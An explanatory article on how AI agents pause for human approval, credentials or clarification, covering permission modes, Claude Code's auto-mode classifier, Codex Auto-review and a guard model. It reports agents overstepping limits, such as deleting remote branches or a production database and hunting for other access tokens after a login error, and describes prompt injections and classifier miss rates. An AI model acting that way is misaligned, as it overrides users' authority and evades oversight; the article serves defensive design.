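# Human-in-the-loop feedback for autonomous agents on remote systems

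## What a remote agent is and why it stops to ask a person

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task step by step, using software tools to take actions. It can edit files, fill in forms on a website or change a server's settings, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Much of this work happens on remote systems, such as websites, servers, cloud accounts and other machines that the agent acts on while the person is elsewhere. Sooner or later the agent needs something from that person, such as permission to go ahead, a login or a missing fact. Human-in-the-loop feedback is the general name for what the person supplies.

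Researchers do not agree on where ordinary software ends and an agent begins. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, set practical conditions for inclusion instead of choosing a definition. Among other things, a product had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own and be able to change things on a computer, which rules out programs that can only chat. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a cycle in which an agent plans, takes a step, checks the result and corrects course, repeating this until it has finished or has to turn to a person.

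An agent's model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which requests one action such as a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer), a click or a web request. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. The harness can also hold a request until a person approves it. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how engineers build these systems, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) therefore treat autonomy as a harness setting that can be adjusted for each task, each tool or a whole organization. For example, the same model may run commands freely on a test machine but need approval for each command on a live one.

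Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent to "move the shop's database to a larger server and shut down the old one", then goes out. The agent opens the cloud provider's website, where logging in requires a password and a second factor, a code sent to the owner's phone. After logging in, the agent finds two database servers. One supplies data to the shop's website. The other is left over from an earlier move and may hold the only copy of several years of orders. "The old one" could mean either server, and permanently shutting down either one also erases its disk.

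The login page is a security boundary, a point where a system requires proof of identity or additional authority. The cloud provider created it, so the agent's developer cannot remove it by changing a setting in the harness.

### Permission, credentials and answers

Three different things are missing, and supplying one does not supply the others. The owner may see only one problem, which is that the agent got stuck.

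The agent lacks authority at the delete command. It may well have the technical means to erase the disk, but it does not know whether the owner allows it. It therefore sends an approval request, so that the owner can allow or refuse a specific action or plan. At the login page, the agent lacks identity, meaning proof that it acts for the account's owner. It needs a credential prompt, a request that the owner log in, enter the code or otherwise supply authority the agent does not have. When there are two candidate servers, the agent lacks information. It asks a clarifying question to find out what the owner wants, as distinct from what the owner permits.

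Security engineers have long treated permission and proof of identity as separate matters. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separate three problems for agents, which are identification (which agent is this?), authentication (can it prove it?) and authorization (what may it do?). In the shop example, once the owner has typed in the code, the agent may hold a session with the owner's full powers, including the power to delete both servers, although the owner has agreed to lose only one. The scope of the credential, meaning the set of resources and operations it covers, is then wider than the scope of the permission. The provider receives a delete command from a logged-in account and may have no way of telling whether a person approved it.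 Booth and colleagues ask industry how an organization can bind an agent's identity to a human's, so that the system carrying out an action can recognize a person's approval of it. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as soliciting comments.

The agent can often find missing information alone. For example, it could check which server the website connects to. Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can close by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. Whether the owner still wants the leftover server is a question of intent. If the agent skips the check and sends an approval request reading "Delete the old server?", the owner can say yes and still lose the wrong server, because the request is as ambiguous as the original instruction.

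It also matters who grants the permission. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, in order to divert it from its user's task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox that contains an email with instructions to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. In the shop's case, it could be a text file on one of the servers, stating that the owner has already agreed to wipe the backups. A model that believes the file is mistaken about who authorized the wipe. An approval request is a useful check in large part because it goes to the owner.

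Agents have made mistakes involving each of these needs in practice. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes several cases adapted from its internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server that matched a search pattern, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster and picked the closest match. A third agent hit a login error partway through its task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking anyone. Anthropic chose these cases to illustrate what one of its safety features should block, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

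There is some evidence on how often agents ask for each thing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces its breakdown of why Claude Code, a coding agent, stops of its own accord:

| Reason for stopping | Share | Kind of need |
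|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Information |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Information |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Information |
| To request missing credentials, tokens or access | 12% | Identity |
| To get approval before taking an action | 11% | Authority |

Sorted this way, information accounts for 69% of the stops, roughly six times the share of either credentials or approval. The categories overlap, since a person who chooses between two approaches also authorizes one of them. The breakdown also covers only stops that the model initiated. A harness with permission rules generates its own approval requests, so the 11% for approval is a poor guide to how often people click "allow". Programmers are also an unusual population, because their agents often run on a machine where the person has already logged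 in to most things. An agent working on other people's websites probably encounters more login pages.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the agent cannot proceed past a given point until a person answers. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, call such a point a checkpoint, where execution pauses for "human permission, clarification, or other input". With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds while a person watches and can stop it. If the owner falls asleep before the agent deletes a server, an agent that needs an answer will leave the job unfinished, while one that proceeds unless someone objects may delete the server.

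Staufer and colleagues found that five of the 30 products they studied had a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions live. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that run on their own had none. People often step in to give the agent information. In the figures that The Decoder reproduces, 32% of interruptions of Claude Code were to provide missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

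Watching an automated system is demanding, and it was long before language models. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation was creating jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Speed adds to the problem for a remote agent. The owner has time to halt a database copy that runs for an hour, but may not have time to halt a deletion that takes a second.

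The developer does not entirely control whether a person is in the loop. A developer may intend the shop's agent to run without one, but if the provider sends its code only to the owner's phone, the owner is in the loop for that step.

Stopping to ask can prevent a wrong action, but it makes the agent depend on someone being there to answer. An owner at a desk can answer the question about the two servers in ten seconds, which may save years of orders. If the agent asks at two in the morning, the shop stays on its small server until breakfast. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that always pushes through risks misreading what the user intended. Asking more often doesn't necessarily make the agent safer, because people tune out prompts that come too often (approval fatigue). Anthropic also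 reports that Claude Code is working for longer without a person, so it is more likely that nobody will be at the screen when it asks a question. The company trains its models to pause when a situation is ambiguous. Claude checks in roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more, but the number of check-ins doesn't show whether it asks about the right things.

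### Levels of automation and the five user roles

The idea that control can pass from person to machine by degrees comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied vehicles and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance, and set out ten levels of automation. At level 1, the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it over for execution. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, it selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it. The boundary between human in the loop and human on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

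The scale sorts systems by what the computer does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort them by what is left for the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without user involvement, and they argue that this is a choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action. An agent that can only call a calculator can run unattended all day. Applied to the shop's database, their five roles come out like this:

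| Level and role | What the user does | The database move |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The owner runs the migration and the agent suggests commands |
| L2, collaborator | Shares planning and work, and can take over at any time | The owner sets up the new server while the agent copies data |
| L3, consultant | Gives direction and preferences when the agent asks | The agent drafts a plan and asks which server the owner means |
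| L4, approver | Resolves what the agent cannot: blockers, credentials, consequential sign-offs | The owner enters the code and confirms the deletion |
| L5, observer | Reads the logs; has an emergency off-switch | The owner learns afterwards which server is gone |

In this scheme, responding to credential prompts is part of the approver's role. Agents at lower levels also ask for logins, but they come to the user for advice and joint planning as well. An L4 agent contacts the user only when it has failed and cannot continue, needs a password or key that the user has not shared, or needs approval for a consequential action. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The user can specify in advance that every login screen requires approval. The agent then collects its sources, identifies the ones behind a login and prompts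 for credentials. Later it tries to use an analysis tool that requires a key, and if the user has none to give, it changes the analysis to avoid the tool. The shop's agent cannot work around a missing login this way, because it cannot move the database without getting into the account.

Moving the user from consultant to approver also changes how the agent raises a missing fact. In the same illustration, an L3 agent may ask what format the user wants for the report, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation. This is harmless for a report, but with the two servers, the agent would choose one and ask the owner to approve it instead of asking which one to use. A hasty yes then lets the agent's guess stand. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of L4.

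An L5 agent has no way to consult a person. When it meets an obstacle, it tries solutions until one works or changes its approach to avoid the problem. At a login page, it can only use credentials someone supplied beforehand, give up on that route, or look for another way in, as the agent in Anthropic's incident log did when it searched for tokens.

The five levels are a conceptual scheme that Feng and colleagues illustrate with sketches but have not tested on users. Staufer and colleagues were still able to use it to rate their 30 products as these stood at the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly fell between L1 and L3, browser agents at L4 and L5, and business agents, once deployed, between L3 and L5. These ratings are based on public documentation and some use of demos, not on systematic tests of how the agents behave. A single product can also span several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranged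 from L2 to L4, so a user may not foresee that a particular request will trigger real actions on a website. Approval requirements also varied widely. Command-line agents required confirmation for file edits and commands, while four of the browser agents required it only for high-risk steps such as logins and payments. ChatGPT Agent stopped for approval at an online checkout, whereas Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, proceeded without asking once the user had started it.

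## Which actions trigger a request for approval

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a session, far more than most people want to review, so the harness has to separate the calls that can run immediately from those that must wait for approval. Developers use four methods. The harness can request approval for every call, check each call against fixed rules, or request approval only when a call would reach outside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the agent can reach regardless of what it tries to do. It can also pass the call to an action classifier, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person.

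Most products combine several of these. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, went through the public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports of 21 production agent systems as they stood in April 2026. They counted how many offered each kind of protection:

| Mechanism | What it involves | Systems, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
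| Scope configuration | A person sets which files, tools and networks the agent may touch | 16 |
| Runtime approval | The agent pauses while a person allows or refuses an action | 15 |
| Policy specification | A person writes rules for the agent's behavior | 14 |
| Trust labeling | A person marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Software compares each action with the user's original request | 0 |

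Wang and colleagues interpret the zero count for intent anchoring as a sign that companies have learned not to let a model judge what a user wants. That count seems to conflict with the inclusion of Claude Code among the 21 systems, because its auto mode, launched in March 2026, compares risky actions with what the user asked for. The other counts are a fair guide to what products offer, though a product counts as having runtime approval whether it requests approval fifty times an hour or once a week.

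### Asking every time

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Reading files in the working directory needs no approval. The harness decides whether to stop based on little more than the type of action, and whenever it stops, it requests approval.

This can produce too many requests. Wang and colleagues note that one instruction to Claude Code, such as "refactor the authentication module", can produce dozens. In the shop's database move, the owner might approve forty commands that copy tables and check file sizes, and then see the request to delete a server presented in the same format. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put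 the figure at 97%. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so even careful users would accept nearly all of them, but this means that nearly all of the interruptions made no difference to what the agent did.

### Fixed allow and deny rules

A harness with fixed rules compares the text of a tool call with patterns written in advance. Depending on the rule, the harness runs the call, asks a person for approval or refuses it. GitHub's Copilot CLI, for example, accepts lists of allowed and denied tools at startup. In Claude Code, deny rules apply in every mode, including `bypassPermissions`, which skips almost every other check. Another mode, meant for unattended scripts, refuses any call that would otherwise prompt the user for approval. Fixed rules are fast and give the same result every time, and persuasive text doesn't affect how they match.

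The text of a command is a poor guide to what it does. A rule that forbids the cloud provider's delete command doesn't stop a short Python script from sending the same request over the web. Similarly, an allow rule that looks narrow can permit almost anything. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allow every command beginning with "python". Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands. It puts the share who allow any shell command at 5%, and the share whose rules cover a whole scripting language, which permits nearly as much, at another 43%.

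Fixed rules also don't account for context. An agent may use the same command, with a different server number, to delete a test server it created ten minutes ago or the server with the only copy of the shop's orders. Rules accumulate too, because each click on "always allow" adds one and people rarely remove them.

### The edge of a sandbox

With a sandbox, the operating system confines the agent to certain folders and network connections, so the harness doesn't have to interpret the command. The agent asks a person only when it needs to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works this way. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default and can typically touch only the current workspace. The user also chooses an approval policy. Under `on-request`, the agent works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to leave. Under `untrusted`,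 it asks before running any command outside a trusted set, which is again a fixed rule. Under `never`, it doesn't ask.

Sandboxing closes the Python loophole, because a script that tries to open a network connection fails just as a typed command would. It also reduces approval requests. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when sandboxed commands run without approval.

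But whether an action reaches outside the sandbox is only loosely related to how much harm it does. Fetching a public web page does, and OpenAI complains that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to ask permission for that. Yet an agent can overwrite a week of work that nobody has backed up without leaving the sandbox.

This method is least suited to work on remote systems. Nearly every step of the database move runs on the cloud provider's machines, so the owner must either approve each step or let the sandboxed agent reach the provider without asking. Access that allows the copying may well allow the deletion too. Wang and colleagues report that Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a development task in July 2025 because a similarly over-broad configuration gave it write access to production.

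### Claude Code's auto mode

An action classifier is supposed to catch what patterns and boundaries miss, by judging what an action would do and whether the user wants it. Anthropic's auto mode is the best documented example. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may overreach, taking a step that serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user allowed. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared server for a test machine. A prompt injection may have hijacked it. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overreach and honest mistakes because it had found examples in internal testing.

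Each tool call goes to one of three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately. So does anything covered by the user's own narrow allow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder run immediately too, because version control (software that keeps earlier copies of files) lets a person review them afterwards.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

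When a session enters auto mode, the harness sets aside any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as the "python" rule. Otherwise the classifier would never receive the commands that could cause the most damage.

The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers with a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, to block or allow an action. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking, but most actions pass and run. If the filter flags an action, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before answering, and this second answer is final. Reasoning only about flagged actions saves Anthropic money, but it also means that the second stage cannot block an action the filter has allowed.

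The harness gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot defend an action by claiming, for example, that the user implicitly approved it. It also removes tool results, because prompt injections arrive in them. If a web page instructs the agent to send a file of passwords to some address, the classifier receives the command that sends the file but not the page, and nothing the user wrote justifies that command. A separate probe scans incoming content and warns the agent when something resembles an injection, so an attack has to get past both the probe and the classifier.

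Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. Including the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. With tool calls alone, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier cannot check where a detail came from. In the shop's case, it would receive the owner's sentence about shutting down "the old one" and a command to delete a server by number, but not the list of servers the agent had read. It therefore could not tell which of the two servers the number belongs to, or whether it belongs to either.

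The classifier's instructions include more than twenty default rules about what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The classifier treats a chain of commands as one action and checks what a script would do before letting the agent run it. It treats anything the agent decided to do by itself as unauthorized until the user authorizes it, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. Anthropic notes that, by default, the classifier treats only the working directory and the project's configured remote repositories as trusted. It blocks writes to a team's cloud storage until someone adds that storage to the settings, and the shop's owner would probably have to do the same for the database account.

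The agent usually handles a block without asking a person. It receives the refusal and the reason, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and goes back to manual approval. If the agent is running from a script with nobody to ask, the harness ends the process instead. Sometimes the agent asks the user for approval after a single block. For a few actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, the classifier should refuse even if the user approves, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

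Anthropic describes some agent actions that were blocked in its own offices. Someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. In another session, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic chose these examples itself, but they show a kind of mismatch between request and action that no list of forbidden commands would reliably catch.

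Users originally had to switch auto mode on. From August 14, 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another mode. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. According to the current documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, though users and administrators can change this. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include deleting the shop's server.

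### How often auto mode gets it wrong

A check's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Anthropic's results from March 2026 cover three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions; 52 real cases of overreach, from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later; and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

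| | False positives, real calls | False negatives, real overreach | False negatives, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter plus reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

To see what these rates mean in practice, suppose that agents make 10,000 tool calls and 10 of them are dangerous, leaving 9,990 harmless ones:

| | Fast filter alone | Filter plus reasoning |
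|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 9,990 × 8.5% ≈ 849 | 9,990 × 0.4% ≈ 40 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 10 × 6.6% ≈ 0.7 | 10 × 17% = 1.7 |
| Dangerous actions among all those blocked | about 1 in 92 | about 1 in 6 |

The reasoning stage prevents about 809 needless blocks but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a needless block and a dangerous action each do. But if the fast filter were used alone and every block went to a person, only about one in 92 requests would involve a dangerous action, and the person would soon learn to click "allow". Auto mode would also be hard to use. The fast filter alone blocks 8.5% of harmless calls, so a session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 of them. With the reasoning stage, the rate falls to 0.4%, and a session reaches the limit after about 5,000.

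The 10 dangerous actions are an assumption. The 17% is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also include only overreach that somebody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a command that overwrites shared history, but wrongly treated a narrower permission from the user as consent to it. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes. The classifier took the phrase to cover overwriting history, which the user had never mentioned. Sometimes the classifier applied the user's approval of an earlier, similar action to the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every fix it found did at least as much harm as good. The shop's owner could run into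 the same error, because the owner told the agent to shut down *a* server.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off every check, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews each action. The second group may be small, since auto mode blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the 1,053 paid testers did in a later Anthropic study.

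The company has since given the classifier some of the context it lacked. The classifier now checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there, and it receives the current state of the repository before the agent runs a command that could discard work. Researchers at Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, still got harmful actions past the strengthened classifier.

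### Codex Auto-review

In OpenAI's equivalent, the agent requests approval when it needs to go outside its sandbox. *Auto-review* says that only the reviewer changes. Eligible requests go to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user, while the sandbox, approval policy, and limits on files and network stay the same. If the policy is set to `never`, the agent makes no requests, so there is nothing to review.

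According to OpenAI's account of how it runs Codex internally, the reviewing agent receives the planned action and recent context. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given sufficient authorization. It considers what the user intended, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. Anthropic's classifier has a similar task, so OpenAI's reviewing agent is likely to misjudge consent too, although OpenAI's account gives no comparable miss rate.

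Claude Code's classifier reviews every shell command that the user's rules have not already settled. Codex runs most commands inside the sandbox without review, and its reviewing agent handles only the few that need to leave it. This means fewer reviews, but a command that wipes the workspace runs without one. OpenAI's reviewer receives "recent context", which sounds broader than Anthropic's input of only user messages and tool calls. If that context includes tool results, the reviewer is more likely to work out which server a number refers to, but also more likely to be exposed to a planted instruction.

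OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it handles. That approval rate, like the 97% for Claude Code's users, is ambiguous because the requests could be mostly harmless or the reviewer could be lenient.

### Execute, ask or refuse

A classifier that can only allow or block has no good answer for an action that is fine if the owner meant it and a disaster if not. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small guard model with three possible outputs for each tool call: execute, ask or refuse. When it outputs "ask", it also writes a reason and a question for the person. The training labels follow a list of fourteen triggers, which apply to the database move roughly as follows:

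| Output | Triggers | In the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | Reading data; a single limited change; a change whose target earlier steps have settled; a reversible change to a name or link | Listing the servers |
| Ask | A missing detail; unclear authority; an irreversible, high-impact action; an ambiguous target; an unchecked assumption | Deleting "the old one" when two servers fit |
| Refuse | Leaking data; destroying audit records; stealing credentials; harming a named person; disabling a service | Sending the order history to a stranger |

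The "ask" output covers both approval requests and clarifying questions, so a guard can correctly choose "ask" and still write the wrong question. Safety Sentry's accuracy figures do not measure how the question is worded.

To build their dataset, Chen and colleagues ran copies of nine real business applications, including a ticketing system, a medical records system and a password manager, and filled them with invented content. An agent worked through tasks in them without making any safety judgments. For each step, two language models independently labeled what a guard should have done, and the researchers settled disagreements and audited the entire test set, reaching 92% agreement. They kept the email server, Mailu, out of the training data. Adding records from five public benchmarks brought the corpus to 9,203 records, 1,436 of which formed the main test set. The guard is a fine-tuned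 version of Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked | Refused when it should have refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.05% | 4.96% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |

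DeepSeek-V3 has the lowest rate of needless questions only because it hardly ever asks. The comparison favors Safety Sentry, which was trained on thousands of examples labeled under the same scheme as the test, while the other models worked from a prompt. On the unfamiliar email server, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank to 4.6 points (85.4% against 80.8%), and it asked needless questions more often (16.5% against 11.5%). Training on the right kind of example clearly helps, but a good part of Safety Sentry's 18-point lead on the main test seems to come from its familiarity with that test.

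Safety Sentry does better at adapting to the individual user. Some records include a note about the user's preferences, for instance that they want to confirm every irreversible change or have already cleared a routine one. Chen and colleagues selected pairs of records in which adding the note reverses the correct answer. With the note present, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy dropped from 72.5% to 56.5%, while Safety Sentry's dropped only from 88.4% to 87.0%. In a separate test with contradictory or outdated notes, Safety Sentry's accuracy fell from 87% to 81%. Outdated notes are likely to be common because people change their minds about what an agent may do.

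An operator can also change how often the guard requests approval, without retraining it, by adjusting the minimum probability that "execute" must have, relative to "ask", before an action runs. This setting doesn't affect refusals. The value that gave the fewest errors of both kinds was 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a structured database and 0.38 for the ticketing system.

The test actions are far more dangerous than ordinary work, and only 38% of them should run without a question. If 9,990 of 10,000 actions should run, as in the earlier example, the guard's needless-question rate of 5.05% would produce about 500 needless questions. Auto mode's two stages would produce about 40 needless blocks, most of which a person never hears about. These rates come from different tests and are only roughly comparable, but a guard that looks balanced on a test split into equal thirds could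 still tire its users with questions in ordinary work. The guard also adds 1.57 seconds to each step, which takes the agent 3.75 seconds without it.

### A comparison under prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection. The testers wrote 72 attack scenarios, aimed at leaking data, committing fraud or stealing credentials, and ran each one ten times. Anthropic did not have access to the scenarios.

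| Model and permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Full Access | 19.03% |

These figures show little about how well auto mode's classifier works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack with the permission checks off, leaving almost nothing for the classifier to stop. The figures are more informative about Auto-review, since about 70% fewer attacks succeeded with it than with Full Access. The difference between the two companies' products in this test seems to come mainly from the underlying models.

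There are other reasons not to rely on the ranking. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same custom browser connection and did not test the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, which are important for an agent that works on websites. The testers had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Both products were mid-July 2026 versions, and OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. An attacker who can study one product and keep adapting would probably succeed more often than a fixed set of 72 scenarios.

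### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

In all of these designs, the check stays equally strict until someone changes the setting, however well or badly the agent performs. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, proposes graduated autonomy in its companion report on agents. Under this approach, approval requirements loosen only as an agent shows that it is reliable. Developers would use data on the agent's performance to decide when to loosen them, and the organizations that deploy agents would match the checks to each action's risk, complexity and reversibility.

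Users already relax approval requirements when they click "always allow", though probably more because they have lost patience with the requests than because the agent has a good record. A system that relaxed requirements based on the agent's record would also need to tighten them after a mistake. Wang and colleagues found that only two of their 21 systems, Cursor and OpenClaw, support any narrowing of what an agent may do.

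A clean record also does little to establish reliability when dangerous actions are rare. An agent that does something dangerous once in every thousand actions, on average, has a better than one-in-three chance of completing its first thousand without incident. The record may also cover a different kind of action from the one being considered. After the agent has run forty copy commands without a problem, the shop's owner has good reason to stop requiring approval for copies, but hardly any more reason than before to trust the agent with the deletion.

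## How a request reaches the person and the agent resumes

Once the harness flags an action for approval, it has to contact a person, wait for an answer and then carry out exactly what the person agreed to, and most of the difficulty comes from the wait.

Suppose the shop's agent has worked out that "the old one" means db-1, the server the website currently uses. It finishes copying the database to the larger server at 17:30. It then proposes to switch the website over and delete db-1 at 02:00, when few customers are shopping. The owner approves at 18:00 and goes out. Customers keep ordering all evening, and their orders are saved only on db-1 because the website still connects to it. The owner's approval still allows the agent to delete db-1 at 02:00, which would erase those orders.

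The request was accurate when the agent sent it, and the owner had good reason to say yes. To catch the problem, the harness has to treat the request as a record that passes through several states:

| State | What happens | In the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model writes a tool call | "Delete db-1 at 02:00" |
| Intercepted | The harness holds the call before it runs | Nothing reaches the cloud provider |
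| Saved | The harness stores the call and the agent's progress | The agent's process can shut down |
| Delivered | The request reaches someone who may decide | The owner's phone buzzes at 17:50 |
| Answered | The person approves, refuses or edits | The owner approves at 18:00 |
| Rechecked | The harness tests whether the approval still applies | This should happen at 02:00 |

The request can then end in four ways. The harness executes the call, or the agent revises the call and submits a new request. If the person refused, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another approach. If the time limit has passed, the request expires.

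### What to save at the pause

To continue hours later, possibly on another machine, the agent needs more than the question and the answer. The harness has to store:

- the exact tool call, with its target and arguments
- the agent's progress, including the conversation, the results of earlier calls and its place in the plan
- an identifier, so that the answer reaches the right waiting agent
- who may answer, and until when
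- the facts that made the action acceptable, such as "every order on db-1 is also on the new server"
- the version of the software that saved the record

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* documents approvals in the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The SDK turns a paused run into text that a developer can keep in a database and load in another process. The text includes the application's own data, the decisions people have already made and any subagents waiting to continue. Storing it therefore also stores any secrets in the application's data, such as the cloud provider's password. Because the developer may update the software during a long wait, OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved run and keeping two versions of the SDK installed side by side, so that an old run can resume under the version that saved it.

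In outline, a harness that follows the whole sequence could work like this:

```
when the agent proposes a call:
    if the call needs no approval: run it and continue
    request = {
        id:          a new unique identifier
        call:        the exact command, target and arguments
        conditions:  facts that must still hold when it runs
        approver:    the person responsible for the target
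        expires:     a date and time
        progress:    everything the agent needs to continue
    }
    save the request, send it to the approver, stop the agent

when an answer arrives:
    load the request by its id
    if the sender is not the approver: ignore the answer
    otherwise: record the decision

when the call is due:
    if refused:                      resume the agent with the refusal
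    if unanswered or expired:        take the safe default
    if a condition no longer holds:  resume the agent with that fact
    if already marked "started":     ask the remote system what happened
    otherwise:
        mark the request "started"
        run the saved call
        resume the agent with the result
```

The harness runs the saved call instead of telling the model to go ahead, because the model would then have to write the command again, and the new version might differ from the one the owner read.

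### Four implementations

Existing toolkits differ mainly in where they keep the saved state during the pause. In LangGraph, LangChain's library for laying out an agent's work as a graph of steps, any step can call the `interrupt` function to wait for a person. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools. Under MCP's *Elicitation* (2026), the server behind a tool can show the user a form partway through a job. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give work to another. According to A2A's *Life of a Task*, the receiving agent works until the task is finished, for instance completed or failed, or enters one of two interrupted states, input-required and auth-required.

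| | Where the saved state stays | What the person can answer | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | In the developer's database, under a thread ID | Whatever the developer's code accepts | The interrupted step runs again from its beginning |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Wherever the application puts it | Approve or reject, once or for the rest of the run | From the interrupted point |
| MCP form question | With the agent's software, which returns it to the tool's server | Accept and submit, decline, or cancel | The agent's software sends the original request again, with the answer |
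| A2A input-required | With the remote agent's server | A message supplying what is missing | The remote agent continues the same task |

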